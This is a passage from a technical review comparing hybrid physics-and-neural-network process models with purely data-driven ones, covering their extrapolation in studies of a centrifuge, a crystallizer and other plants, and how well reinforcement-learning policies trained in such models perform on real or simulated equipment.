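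The simple model takes over only if the network's correction fades towards zero away from the data. An ordinary network's correction may instead level off at an arbitrary value or keep growing. Where the correction does fade, the hybrid predicts only as well as the simple model.

A Dutch group tested serial hybrids on real data from the enzymatic conversion of penicillin G. In *Understanding and applying the extrapolation properties of serial gray-box models*, Van Can, Te Braake and colleagues (1998) distinguished several types of extrapolation and related each to a part of the model. In a follow-up, *An efficient model development strategy for bioprocesses based on neural networks*, Van Can et al. (1999) examined one of these types. They fitted models only to batches at constant temperature, then used them to predict batches in which the temperature varied. The serial hybrid predicted these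 batches reliably, unlike the data-driven model. A mechanistic model managed it only after the team had built in more knowledge.

The reduced-input argument explains this result well. If the rate depends only on the current concentrations and temperature, a set of batches at different constant temperatures can cover the same combinations of these values as a batch with a changing temperature. This is useful for reinforcement learning because a policy may move the controls much more often than the operators ever did.

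### Why random test splits mislead

A model's apparent ability to extrapolate depends heavily on how its developers choose the test data. They usually set aside a random share of the measurements. Suppose a reactor's temperature is recorded every minute and drifts by a tenth of a kelvin between readings. If the developers set aside a random 20% of the readings, about 96% of the test points have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. A model can then score well by interpolating between neighbours, even if it would predict badly at temperatures outside the training range.

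Test data that depend on the training data share its anomalies, such as those caused by a drifting sensor or an unusual delivery of feed. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) explains that a model seems to generalise better than it does when both sets contain patterns that are absent from the wider population.

Random splitting is a problem in other fields too. *Machine learning for rarefied gas transport in vacuum and micro/nano systems* (2026) describes it as the most common flaw in evaluating models of gas flow at very low pressures and very small scales, because neighbouring cases in a dense series of simulations are near-duplicates. It recommends withholding the extreme values of each parameter and reporting that error separately from the error inside the range. *Data-driven tool wear prediction in milling, based on a process-integrated single-sensor approach* (2024) uses runs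 that each follow a cutting tool from new to worn out. It keeps each run entirely in either the training set or the validation set, then tests the models on a second, similar process.

Choosing a model's settings causes a separate bias. Cross-validation divides the data into parts and tests the model on each part in turn, after fitting it to the others. If the engineer also uses those test results to choose the size of the network, the results will overstate the model's accuracy. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the settings using only the training data, but it does not address test points that have close neighbours in the training set.

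### A centrifuge at untested speeds

An experiment with a laboratory centrifuge shows how much difference the split can make. In *Enhancing decanter centrifuge process design with data-driven material parameters in multi-compartment modeling*, Zhai, Ehret and colleagues (2024) studied a machine that spins a suspension so that the solids settle against the wall. A screw pushes the sediment out at one end, and the clarified liquid leaves at the other. The team ran it with three powders in water and collected 238 data points.

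The mechanistic model split the machine into compartments and applied mass balances between them. In the serial hybrid, a network supplied a correction factor for the settling speed and a measure of how much the screw compacts the sediment. In the parallel hybrid, the network corrected the mechanistic model's prediction of the solids content. In the data-driven model, it predicted the solids content directly.

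In nested cross-validation, the three models were about equally accurate and clearly better than the mechanistic model alone. Zhai and colleagues consider this a test of interpolation, because several data points could represent similar conditions. They then trained the models on a narrow range of spinning speeds, with 101 points for training and 137 for testing. The full dataset covered forces from 11 to 1,353 times gravity, but the training data covered only 178 to 280 times gravity for limestone and 547 to 906 for the other two powders.

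In this test, the data-driven network's error for the clarified liquid rose the most, and some of its predicted solids contents were negative. The serial hybrid's error stayed close to its level in cross-validation, and the parallel hybrid's error was between the other two. When the machine turns slowly, little settles, so the liquid should leave with nearly as much solid as the feed contained. The serial hybrid predicted this, while the parallel hybrid predicted a smaller rise in solids. For one of the powders, the data-driven network predicted clearer liquid at lower speeds. For the sediment, all three models' errors also rose, but they differed less. A few points at 11 times gravity, where samples were hard to collect, caused much of that error.

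The reduced-input argument can't explain the serial hybrid's success, because its network received the g-force as an input and also had to extrapolate. The hybrid more likely succeeded because its mechanistic equations already described how faster spinning speeds up settling, so the network only had to adjust them. The study covers one machine and one way of restricting the data. Restricting the data also shrank the training set, which may account for part of the data-driven network's decline.

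### Seven batches from a crystallizer

*Evaluating Extrapolation of Modular Hybrid Process Models for Pilot-Scale Batch Separation Processes* (Villumsen, Huusom and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of the physics a network should replace, which is a separate question from whether to include physics at all. The test plant is a pilot-scale crystallizer used for teaching at the Technical University of Denmark. Steam heats a citric acid solution under vacuum, and water evaporates until crystals form. The operators keep adjusting the steam, vacuum and stirring to stop the tank from foaming over, so the batches differ considerably.

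The mechanistic model has a mass balance and an energy balance, which need two quantities:

evaporation rate = k·(p_sat(T)·x − p)

heat input = UA·(T_steam − T).

Here p_sat(T) is the vapour pressure of water at temperature T, x is the mole fraction of water in the solution, p is the pressure in the vessel, and k and UA are fitted constants. Villumsen and colleagues compared this baseline with four ways of adding learned parts:

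- A linear correction multiplies the expressions by linear functions of T and x.
- A neural correction does the same with a small network.
- Fully neural terms replace the expressions with a network, which also receives the steam pressure and, for evaporation, the vessel pressure.
- Learned physical relations keep the expressions but use polynomials for the vapour pressure of water and for the link between steam pressure and steam temperature.

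The team had data from seven batches and withheld each whole batch in turn as the test. They chose each model's settings using the other six batches, fitting to five and checking on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had checked on each of the six. They then refitted the model to all six and predicted the withheld batch from its starting conditions.

The loss combines the errors in temperature and mass, each divided by a typical value. These are the average losses in hundredths, with the standard deviation across the seven test batches:

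| Model | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic baseline | 2.77 | 3.32 ± 1.01 |
| Linear correction | 1.85 | 1.88 ± 0.61 |
| Neural correction | 1.79 | 2.27 ± 1.96 |
| Fully neural terms | 1.20 | 2.91 ± 2.77 |
| Learned physical relations | 2.33 | 13.4 ± 2.49 |

The fully neural terms fitted the training data best, but their loss more than doubled on new batches, while the linear correction's loss barely changed. The difference of 0.39 between the two kinds of correction is weak evidence that linear corrections are more accurate on average, because there were only seven batches and the difference is small compared with the variation between them. There is better evidence that linear corrections are more consistent, because the neural versions did much worse on some batches than on others, and an engineer can't tell in advance which batches those will be.

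Villumsen and colleagues describe the fully neural version as data-driven, but its outputs still go into the mass and energy balances, which makes it a serial hybrid. The experiment therefore compares hybrids that differ in how much of the model is learned, and it doesn't include a model without balances. It shows that balances alone don't make a learned rate reliable on a new batch.

The choice of inputs may partly explain this. Both kinds of correction depend only on T and x, so a new steam pressure or vacuum acts through the physical formulas. The fully neural terms take the pressures as direct inputs, so they have to extrapolate when a pressure is outside the training range.

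The worst model, which contained no neural network, replaced an established, accurate formula for the vapour pressure of water with a curve fitted to six batches. Vapour pressure rises steeply with temperature, so a small error in the fit can cause a large error in the evaporation rate. A version that kept the evaporation formula and learned only the heat input performed about as well as the neural corrections.

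More detailed physics didn't guarantee an improvement either. When the team used published vapour-pressure values for citric acid solutions and allowed for their non-ideal behaviour, the test loss was 3.42, slightly worse than with the values for pure water.

The gain for operators was modest. Villumsen and colleagues used the models to predict when crystals would appear, which happened 45 to 90 minutes after the first sample. The typical error was 6.7 minutes with the linear correction and 8.6 minutes with the mechanistic model. Some of the seven batches also probably had operating conditions between those of the others, so withholding them did not test extrapolation.

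### Serial or parallel?

The centrifuge results favour the serial structure, and Schweidtmann and colleagues give a general reason to expect this. A parallel hybrid's correction is itself a data-driven model, so it isn't expected to hold outside its training data. They allow that it may still hold if the correcting network has only a few inputs, or if it uses extra measurements, such as spectra, that stay within the range of the training data when the rest of the process doesn't.

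Some evidence suggests that hybrids do predict better outside their data. In *Hybrid Modeling for Managing Process Changes in Chemical Processing Industries*, Sansana, Rendall and colleagues simulated a biodiesel plant, moved it to two new target concentrations, and used models developed in the old operating region to predict the new one. Hybrids consistently beat both the physical model, which had simplified kinetics, and the data-driven models, which ranged from linear regression methods to random forests and neural networks. The team preferred parallel hybrids for extrapolation.

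However, the same team's *Hybrid Modeling for Extrapolation and Transfer Learning in the Chemical Processing Industries* (2023) describes the same simulated plant and the same set of methods, and prefers serial hybrids. The abstract of their journal article, *Hybrid modeling for improved extrapolation and transfer learning* (2024), confirms that hybrids did better than both alternatives and doesn't recommend either structure. The findings on structure compare as follows:

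| Source | Plant | New conditions | Preferred structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Laboratory centrifuge | Spinning speeds outside the training range | Serial |
| Sansana and colleagues, abstract on process changes | Simulated biodiesel plant | New target concentrations | Parallel |
| Sansana and colleagues, 2023 abstract | Simulated biodiesel plant | New target concentrations | Serial |
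| Villumsen and colleagues | Pilot crystallizer | Whole withheld batches | Linear correction inside the balances |

The biodiesel study is weak support for either structure because the two abstracts contradict each other. Still, there are good reasons why hybrid models could predict better outside their data for some plants than for others, and the reactor example shows the main one.

Suppose the true k is 0.1 per minute at 335 kelvin and 0.2 at 345, and the engineer's assumed rate law has the right shape but gives half the true rate. The data end at 335 kelvin. In the serial hybrid, the network learns k correctly up to that temperature and levels off above it. In the parallel hybrid, the assumed law predicts 33% conversion at the usual flow when the true figure is 50%, so the network learns to add 17 percentage points and keeps adding them everywhere. The last column of this table is for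 a model in which the learned component multiplies the assumed rate law inside the balances, and has learned the factor 2:

| New condition | True conversion | Serial, network replaces the rate law | Parallel | Learned factor on the rate law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 345 kelvin, usual flow | 67% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 335 kelvin, triple flow | 25% | 25% | 31% | 25% |

The parallel hybrid does better at the new temperature because it keeps the assumed law, which correctly predicts that the reaction speeds up. Its exact agreement is a coincidence of these numbers. The serial hybrid does better at the new flow because its balances account for the change in flow, whereas the parallel hybrid applies a correction that was right only at the old flow. If the parallel correction faded to zero outside the data, the predictions would be those of the assumed law, 50% and 14%.

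So the better structure depends on which variable leaves the training range and how good the assumed physics is. A team with a sound rate law that needs predictions at a new temperature would favour the parallel hybrid, while a team with a poor kinetic model that needs predictions at a new flow would favour the serial one.

The learned factor is right in both cases only because the assumed law is wrong by a constant factor. If the law had the wrong dependence on temperature, the factor learned at 335 kelvin would be wrong at 345. Still, a similar arrangement worked in both experimental studies. Villumsen and colleagues' linear correction multiplies a physical rate inside the balances, and Zhai and colleagues' network does much the same to the settling speed. Villumsen and colleagues suggest that their correction carried over to new batches because the mechanistic model's error had a similar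 form in all of them.

A third example comes from a pharmaceutical plant. Di Caprio, Wu and colleagues, in *Hybrid modelling of a batch separation process*, modelled a step that replaces one solvent with another. The mechanistic model alone predicted poorly, so they added simple learned corrections to a heat-transfer constant and to the heat content of the liquid. They fitted these to two batches. In a further batch of half the usual volume, the model explained more than 90% of the variation in the measurements, compared with over 95% in test batches of the normal size. It is an encouraging result from very little data, although a single small batch says little about other changes. (In that paper, "serial" and "parallel" refer to whether the team fitted the two corrections in turn or together, so its comparison of the two has no bearing on model structure.)

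### How much of the advantage depends on the comparison?

Hybrid models often look best when they are compared with weak alternatives or trained on very little data. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025), a review, describes a test on antibody-producing cell cultures. The modellers trained on runs that yielded less than 580 milligrams per litre and tested on runs that yielded more. The hybrid's error rose by 5–10%, while the error of a partial least squares model rose by 50–80%. This test is especially relevant to reinforcement learning because a policy is supposed to outperform the recorded runs. But partial least squares is a linear method, so the result doesn't show how the hybrid would have compared with a neural network.

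In the polymerisation study discussed earlier, Almanasreh and colleagues compared their hybrid with neural networks. With as few as ten data points, the hybrid still followed the conversion after the training period, and more closely than both data-driven models. The conditions favoured the hybrid, because the data came from a mechanistic simulation and the hybrid kept that simulation's equations for everything except the learned term.

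With more data, the gap between model types can close, at least within the range of the training data. *How hybrid models could accelerate process scaleup*, an article in the biotechnology magazine GEN, summarises work by Harini Narayanan and colleagues in which data-driven, hybrid and mechanistic models all interpolated satisfactorily. They needed different numbers of training runs, from 10 for the mechanistic model to 50 for the data-driven one.

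Some data-driven models also cope reasonably well outside their range. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Simulation-Driven Digital Workflow Integrating Bayesian Optimization for Early-Stage Process Design*, trained twelve of them on 2,730 simulations of a methyl acetate plant. The models predicted the carbon yield and the energy cost from five inputs, including reactor temperature and pressure. Trinh and colleagues first tested them on a random 15% of the simulations. They then ran 946 new cases inside the original ranges and 345 in which at least one input went 20% or more beyond its range. These are the average percentage errors in yield for three of the models:

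| Model | Random split | New cases inside the range | Cases outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 1.5% | 1.3% | 7.0% |
| CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees | 3.9% | 12.2% | 44.7% |
| Linear regression | 63.7% | 44.2% | 115.0% |

The best network's error remained moderate outside the range of its training data, although for energy cost it rose from 2.2% to 11.3%. CatBoost did much worse, partly because it uses decision trees, which return constant values beyond the edge of their data.

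These results also illustrate how random splits can overstate a model's accuracy on new inputs. On the random split, CatBoost and the best network each explained 97% of the variation in yield. The simulations used only seven values of each input, so the test cases were new combinations of values already in the training data. CatBoost's error more than tripled on new cases between those values, which required only interpolation.

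A plant engineer can't expect the same from a neural network fitted to operating records, because the simulations had no measurement noise, covered the operating range deliberately and evenly, and described only steady states. Trinh and colleagues also chose the best network partly for its performance outside the range, so that performance looks somewhat better than it would on new cases. The other four networks had yield errors of 15–25% there. Because the study didn't include a hybrid model, it can't show whether built-in physics would have reduced the errors further. It does show that a model without physical equations doesn't necessarily fail just outside its data, especially when the true relationship is smooth and the data are plentiful.

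Staying within the range of the data does not guarantee a useful model either. In the vinyl acetate study, Dake and colleagues searched for the best operating point only within that range. The simulated plant has a single optimum, but searches of the trained models from different starting points found many.

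## How well do policies trained in hybrid models perform?

There is much less evidence on policies than on the hybrid models' predictions, and most of it comes from simulations that use a second, more trusted model in place of the plant. The meaning of a result depends on which model the policy trained in, where researchers tested it and what they compared it with.

### A reactor policy from historical data

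The most direct process example comes from *A novel implicit hybrid machine learning model and its application*, in which Machalek and colleagues fitted an implicit hybrid model of a stirred-tank reactor to 6,000 historical data points. They trained a policy in the model and compared it with one trained directly on the simulated reactor. The two policies performed nearly equally well, although direct training took more than 60,000 interactions. The policy from the hybrid model also performed nearly as well as a conventional gradient-based method and outperformed real-time optimisation, a common industrial practice that periodically recalculates the best operating point from a plant model.

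A plant may already have 6,000 data points in its records, whereas the 60,000 interactions are trials of an unfinished policy. Training in the hybrid model also takes many interactions, but these require only computing time.

The implicit model had a lower modelling error than an explicit hybrid, and both coped with noisy data. However, the abstract reports no policy trained in a purely data-driven model. An ordinary neural network might also learn to model a stirred tank well from 6,000 data points, in which case including the physics would have made little difference to the policy.

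Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities of Hybrid Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Cell Therapy Manufacturing Process Control*, propose the same general approach for making cell therapies, partly because data on those processes are far scarcer.

### A fast model first, then an accurate one

A hybrid model can also provide a first stage of training that takes little compute. Kemmerling, Frahm and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Model for Hot Rolling Pass Schedule Design Using Reinforcement Learning*, tried this for hot rolling, a metal-forming process rather than a chemical one. Rolls thin a hot slab in up to five passes. For each pass, the policy chooses the new thickness and how long to pause afterwards. Its reward falls as the thickness and grain size (which affects the metal's mechanical properties) get further from their targets and as energy use rises.

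Kemmerling and colleagues used RoCaT, an established simulator built on physical equations, in place of the rolling mill. They sampled data from it and fitted models made of many decision trees. The inputs to these models were the pass settings and rough physical estimates of quantities such as temperature, force and grain size. The physics only supplies extra inputs, so this arrangement is neither serial nor parallel. The models' predictions can depart from the physical estimates and are not guaranteed to obey physical rules.

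The physical inputs modestly improved most predictions. The model with these inputs had 19% lower error in grain size than the same kind of model without them, but 16% higher error in temperature.

Training a policy for 2,500 steps took 43.59 hours in RoCaT and 0.17 hours (about ten minutes) in the hybrid model. The final rewards were similar, with each policy measured in the model it was trained in. When the policies trained in the hybrid model moved to RoCaT, their rewards started well below the level reached in training. Another 500 steps in RoCaT raised their rewards to about the level of policies trained only in RoCaT, for a total training time of 7.58 hours. All these results are averages over three policies.

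This drop is one of the few direct signs of how much a hybrid model can overestimate a policy's reward. By itself, it doesn't show how much of the overestimate came from the policy exploiting the model's errors, because an inaccurate model may overestimate the reward of every policy. Kemmerling and colleagues didn't train a policy in the purely data-driven version, so the drop might have been larger or smaller without the physics.

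The time saving is also somewhat overstated. RoCaT ran as a remote service, which added delays, and the team acknowledges that direct training began to converge roughly halfway through. The two-stage method would still take only about a third of that halfway time, which was about 22 hours.

Most plants have no accurate simulator for the second stage, so it would have to run on the plant itself. On a rolling mill, a policy that was still learning would process at least 100 slabs over 500 steps.

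### Tests inside the training model

Some studies test the policy in the same model that trained it. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta et al., 2022) models a large plant that cools buildings with chilled water. The paper calls its model hybrid because it places formulas for the chillers, cooling towers and pumps inside a commercial simulation of fluid flow and heat. The model uses formulas with fitted coefficients and no neural network, so it is closer to a mechanistic model than to the other hybrids discussed here.

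The team compared the model with data from a facility in the United States. Experienced operators know that one chiller uses the least power at low load, but two chillers together use less than one at high load. The model reproduced this switch, which matters because the number of running chillers is the most important decision for the plant's energy use.

Chervonyi and colleagues then ran three learning algorithms on four simple tasks, three times each. In the easiest task, the policy could run one chiller or none, with no limit on temperature, so the best choice was always none. The hardest added a limit on the temperature of the chilled water and ended the episode if the policy chose zero or three chillers. Only one algorithm, DMPO, found the best policy on all four tasks. The team also defined a task in which the policy controls every setting of the plant, but reported no results for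 it.

These results show that standard algorithms can learn in such a model, even though simulating each five-minute step takes about ten seconds. But, like the *PC-Gym* scores, they can't show whether the policies exploit the model's errors, because the policies were tested in the same model they were trained in. The team left transfer to a real facility for future work.

Di Natale and colleagues also trained and tested their policies in a single model, the physically consistent network of a Swiss bedroom, but they had a better benchmark. Heating power enters that model linearly, so they could calculate the best possible heating plan for each test run, assuming perfect knowledge of the weather and the measurement noise. Over almost 2,000 three-day runs, the learned policies typically used about as much energy as the ideal plan, with a little over 20% more discomfort. Two conventional rule-based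 controllers did clearly worse on both measures.

Training was less dependable than these averages suggest. One of the ten runs produced a noticeably worse policy. When the energy penalty was eight times as large, the policy learned never to heat or cool. Most policies needed about five years of simulated time to match the rule-based controllers.

Even so, the learning algorithm found policies that earned nearly all the available reward in the model. If one of these policies performed badly in the real bedroom, the most likely cause would be an error in the model.

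### Changing only the type of model

To find out what the physics contributes, researchers have to change only the model. Ramesh and Ravindran (2022) did this in *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* for seven simulated mechanical systems without friction. In most of them, the policy had to swing up a pole or a chain of linked poles and balance it.

One version of their algorithm used an ordinary neural network that predicts the next state. The other used networks to learn only the potential energy and the mass matrix M, which describes how strongly the system resists being accelerated. The equations of motion then give the acceleration:

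acceleration = M(q)⁻¹·(τ − C(q, v)·v − G(q)).

Here q contains the positions, v the velocities and τ the motor forces. The terms C and G, which account for rotation and gravity, follow from the two learned quantities. This form conserves energy, apart from small numerical errors. It also guarantees that a motor's force accelerates its own joint in the direction of the force, much as the physically consistent networks guarantee that heating warms a room.

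Ramesh and Ravindran tested both sets of policies on the true simulated systems, where the highest possible return is 1,000. The growth rate in this table is how fast two nearby paths of the true system separate while the policy is in control, and a negative rate means they converge. The prediction error is the total over 16 simulated steps.

| System | Growth rate | Error, ordinary model | Error, energy-conserving model | Return, ordinary model | Return, energy-conserving model |
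|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link arm reaching for a point | −0.01 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 943 | 943 |
| Pendulum | −0.08 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 787 | 787 |
| Cart with one pole | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 899 | 900 |
| Cart with two poles | 0.32 | 2.62 | 0.97 | 786 | 828 |
| Two-link pendulum | 0.43 | 4.90 | 2.21 | 765 | 912 |
| Cart with three poles | 0.81 | 18.25 | 1.36 | 757 | 917 |
| Three-link pendulum | 0.62 | 16.03 | 2.82 | 740 | 929 |

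On the first three systems, the ordinary model's errors were three to six times larger, but its policies were just as good. The only benefit of including the physics was to halve the real experience needed, from 250,000 steps to 125,000. On the last three, only the energy-conserving model produced policies that solved the task, with a quarter of the experience. A standard algorithm trained directly on the true systems solved all seven tasks, but on the four harder ones it took 10 million steps, compared with 500,000 with the energy-conserving model.

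The pattern fits the earlier analysis of how one-step errors compound and should carry over to process plants. Better physics may add little to a policy for a reactor in which errors fade, but it could determine whether a policy is useful at all for a reactor that runs hot enough for errors to grow.

The size of the benefit is less likely to carry over. These systems follow the assumed equations exactly, and once the model has learned the energy and the masses, they determine everything else. A reactor's balances are much less informative because they do not specify the reaction rate.

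The data were also more favourable, because the algorithm added new experience from the current policy after every episode and refitted the model. If a policy exploited an error in the model, the next batch of data would tend to reveal it. A plant model fitted once to old records is not corrected in this way.

### Physics with a part missing

El Asri, Sigaud and Thome (2024), in *Physics-Informed Model and Hybrid Planning for Efficient Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning*, tested a situation closer to that of a plant engineer, whose equations are sound but incomplete. They simulated pendulums and carts with friction but omitted it from the model's equations. A neural network had to supply the missing part, and a penalty kept its contribution small so that the model relied mostly on the physics.

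An agent trained in this hybrid model performed much better than the same agent trained in a purely data-driven one, and it matched an agent trained directly on the true system. This is the clearest evidence that a hybrid model can be a better training environment, although the friction omitted from the known equations is a fairly small and simple effect. El Asri and colleagues want to try cases where the known equations are less accurate.

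The complete method also uses the model to plan ahead at every step instead of relying on the policy alone. It needed 2,000 to 15,000 real samples per task to get close to its best performance, compared with 27,000 to 500,000 for the same learning algorithm trained directly on the true systems.

In one study, on the pendulum swing-up task, an agent with a data-driven model eventually performed as well as one with the hybrid model, even though the data-driven model still predicted the motion poorly. A likely reason is that the agent replanned from a fresh measurement at every step, so errors had little time to build up. A good score from a controller that keeps replanning therefore doesn't prove that its model is accurate enough to train a policy in.

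Accurate prediction may not be enough for good control either. El Asri's *Hybrid, Real-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Policy Learning* describes a follow-up on a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to swing up a hanging rod. The hybrid model combined the equations of a double pendulum with a network for friction and the effects of a cable. It predicted the motion more accurately than the competing methods' models. One competing method, a data-driven planner called PETS, never completed the swing-up, even though its predictions improved. The methods differed in more than their models, so PETS may not have failed because its model lacked physics.

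### The nearest comparison for a reactor

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Koopman eNMPC* (Mayfrank, Velioglu and colleagues, 2025) compared physics-informed and plain networks as training environments for a simulated stirred-tank reactor. Every hour, the controller sets the production rate and coolant flow. It earns more by cooling when electricity is cheap, but must keep the concentration, temperature and stock of product within limits. As in the reactor example, the engineer knows the flow and cooling terms in both balances but not the reaction rate.

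Each of ten networks predicted the concentration, the temperature and the unmeasured reaction rate. The physics was a soft constraint, imposed during fitting by penalising predictions that broke the balances at 2,000 points spread over the whole operating range, including areas where the reactor had never run. For comparison, the team trained ten plain networks of almost the same design on measurements alone.

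In both cases, the algorithm ran the current controller on the true simulated reactor, refitted the networks with the new data and then improved the controller in simulated runs of at most eight steps. It repeated this cycle until the controller had run the reactor for 2,500 hours (about 104 days). Mayfrank and colleagues used two kinds of controller: a predictive controller whose safety margins the algorithm could adjust, and an ordinary policy network. They repeated each training run ten times and tested the controllers on the true simulated reactor in ten one-week episodes, with electricity prices that were not in the training data.

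The predictive controller earned higher rewards with physics than without it between 200 and 500 hours of operation. After that, the two versions performed about equally well. The policy networks learned at a similar speed with and without physics, but towards the end some of those without it began to break the limits again. Mayfrank and colleagues call the overall benefit of physics "small but consistent".

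The models themselves differed much more. In one example, each network predicted a full week (168 hours) without correction. After training on 500 hours of data, nine of the ten physics-informed networks were highly accurate, while the plain networks were about as poor as the physics-informed ones had been after 20 hours.

The controllers probably benefited so little from the physics because the training procedure already limited the effect of model errors. Simulated runs lasted only eight steps, and each step used a different network chosen at random, so errors had little chance to accumulate. New data from the controller's own operation could also correct the errors that it exploited. Physics might matter more when a policy trains in 60-step runs on a model that is never refitted. However, the known terms in this study were exactly right, which they wouldn't be for a real plant.

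The comparison includes only the rewards earned on the reactor, not those that the two sets of networks predicted for the same controllers, so it is impossible to tell how much either controller exploited its model.

### From model to office

The fullest account of moving a policy from a physics-informed model to real equipment is *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Jiang, Wang and Dong modelled a student office in Syracuse, New York, trained a policy in that model and used the policy to control the office's heating and cooling.

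Their model predicts the temperature 15 minutes ahead as

T_next = T + f_A(f_B(u) + f_E(T, w)),

where u is the heating or cooling power and w contains the weather, the number of people and the time of day. One network, f_B, handles the equipment and another, f_E, handles everything else that adds or removes heat. A third, f_A, turns the total into a change in temperature. The weights of f_A and f_B are positive, which fixes the sign of the response to heating as described earlier.

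The team also added a term to the fitting loss that penalises errors in how much the temperature changes from one step to the next. The aim was to make the model pay more attention to the fluctuations that the equipment causes. To see which of these features helped, they compared five variants, including an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network with no built-in physics:

| Variant | Separate networks for equipment and disturbances | Extra loss term | Positive weights | Responses in the wrong direction |
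|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | No | No | Yes, and more with more data |
| Structure only | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Structure and loss | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Structure and constraint | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Full model | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

The last column comes from a test called temperature response violation. The tester replaces the recorded heating or cooling with fixed levels of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 kilowatts and compares the predictions. Let T_pred be the temperature the model predicts for the original power and T_check its prediction for the changed power. With added heat, T_check should be the higher of the two, so the measure adds up

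min(T_check − T_pred, 0)

over all time steps. With added cooling, it swaps the two temperatures. A total of zero means that the model never responded in the wrong direction.

Jiang and colleagues trained each variant 30 times on each of five amounts of data, from 7 to 300 days, and tested it on August 2024. The two variants with positive weights had no violations, as their form guarantees. The LSTM's responses got worse with more data. According to the team, this is because a longer record contains more kinds of weather, which makes it harder for the network to isolate the effect of the equipment.

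Splitting the model into separate networks made the responses worse with seven days of data but improved them with larger datasets. The extra loss term made the responses worse in most cases. This result is weak evidence against soft constraints in general, because the term encodes a rule of thumb about fluctuations rather than a physical law such as an energy balance.

Choosing a model by its prediction error would have meant choosing the wrong one, because the LSTM was usually slightly more accurate than the others. In a two-week example, its average error was 0.38°C, against 0.41°C for the full model. A few LSTMs passed the response test, but only by luck. An LSTM's violations kept rising and falling during training even as its accuracy settled.

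The test is only a minimum requirement. A model with no response to heating or cooling would also score zero, because T_check and T_pred would always be equal. Jiang and colleagues suggest comparing the size of the model's response with that measured in deliberate experiments in the real room.

In the field test, a policy trained in the full model set the air supply, the share of outdoor air and the supply temperature. Compared with a controller that followed a standard set of industry rules, the policy reduced the coil-side load by 31.4% over three months, mainly by cooling with outdoor air. This load is the heat that the coils add to or remove from the air, so it excludes the fans' electricity. Discomfort fell from 1.04 to 0.07 °C-h a day, where 1 °C-h is an hour spent one degree outside the comfort range.

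The policy failed twice. The original model had learned from data collected when students used the office, but by the time of the test, heat lamps had replaced the students as the source of indoor heat. As a result, the model overestimated the room temperature, and on 11 February the policy kept cooling the room even though it hadn't reached its upper temperature limit. The team then retrained both the model and the policy on data from the period with the lamps.

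This created the second problem, because the new data covered only about a month of winter. On 11 March the weather was much warmer than in any of that data, and in the afternoon the policy turned off the cooling while the room was too hot. Jiang and colleagues kept the model and retrained the policy on all the historical data. After that, the room stayed close to its upper temperature limit without unnecessary cooling.

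The positive weights prevented neither failure. When the heat source changed, the model still predicted that cooling would lower the temperature, but it used the wrong amount of indoor heat. An outdated heat-transfer constant in a reactor model causes the same kind of error. The immediate cause of the warm-weather failure was that the policy had never been trained in such conditions. A physically consistent model can prepare a policy for hot days only if the training episodes include some.

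The team didn't deploy a policy trained in the LSTM, so the field results can't show how much the physics contributed to the savings. Jiang and colleagues list six earlier trials of reinforcement learning in real buildings, but these don't show it either. Two policies trained in physics-informed learned models saved up to 33% and about 48% of energy. Policies trained in conventional building simulators saved 14% and about 17%, and one trained in a simple thermal model saved between 15% and 50%. The buildings, seasons and baselines all differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. More importantly, the list names no policy trained in a purely data-driven model.

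### The missing experiment

No published study of a process plant seems to have trained the same algorithm in a hybrid model and in a data-driven model and then compared predicted with actual reward for both. Mayfrank and colleagues varied the model but reported only the actual reward. Kemmerling and colleagues saw a gap between predicted and actual reward, but for only one type of model.

Such an experiment would take few resources to run in simulation. A detailed simulator would stand in for the plant, and a conventional controller would operate it within a narrow range to produce realistic records. The researchers would fit a serial hybrid and a data-driven model to the same records, spending equal effort on tuning each. They would then train policies in both models with the same algorithm, reward and episode length, without refitting either model during training.

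The gap between predicted and actual reward isn't enough by itself, but a reference policy, such as the existing controller π₀, can correct for overestimates that all policies share. With J_M for the return in the model and J_P for the return on the plant, as before, a simple measure of exploitation by a trained policy π is

[J_M(π) − J_P(π)] − [J_M(π₀) − J_P(π₀)].

Suppose the existing controller earns 60 on the plant, while the hybrid model predicts 62 and the data-driven model predicts 61. After training, the hybrid model predicts 80 for its policy, which earns 74 on the plant. The data-driven model predicts 95 for its policy, which earns 55. The measure is 6 − 2 = 4 for the hybrid model and 40 − 1 = 39 for the data-driven model, even though the data-driven model was slightly more accurate for the existing controller.

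Each comparison would need many repetitions, because Dake and colleagues found large differences in profit between networks fitted to the same data, and Di Natale and colleagues got one poor policy out of ten from a single model. Comparing two model types, with ten fits of each and five policies per fit, would take 100 training runs. At the 50,000 steps per run that Bloor and colleagues used for the *PC-Gym* reactor, the total would be 5 million simulated steps.

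Saving policies throughout training and running all of them on the simulated plant would also help. If performance collapsed suddenly, as in Kieto's game experiments, testing only the final policy could miss the best one or catch a temporary low. Comparing their results would also show how often each model ranks two policies in the wrong order, and by how much.

The researchers could record how often a policy's simulated runs contain physically impossible predictions, such as negative concentrations or heat without a source. If the data-driven model's false reward came mostly from these predictions, a few hard constraints might remove most of it. If it came from plausible but wrong reaction rates, the hybrid model would probably have a similar problem.

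Comparisons should also use hybrid models whose equations contain realistic errors. In most of the simulated comparisons above, the hybrid model's equations matched the test system exactly, apart from the learned part. A fairer comparison would let the test system's heat-transfer surface foul after the records end, or include a side reaction that the model omits. Repeating the experiment with increasing amounts of fouling would show how inaccurate the equations can be before the data-driven model becomes the better training environment.

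## How can training be kept where the hybrid model is reliable?

The balances in a hybrid model hold at any temperature and concentration, but the learned rate is only as reliable as the data it was learned from. In the reactor example, the network receives the concentration C and temperature T, so its validity domain is the region of the C–T plane where the records support its predicted rate. The flow, feed and cooling water need no separate boundaries, but a change in any of them can push C or T out of the region.

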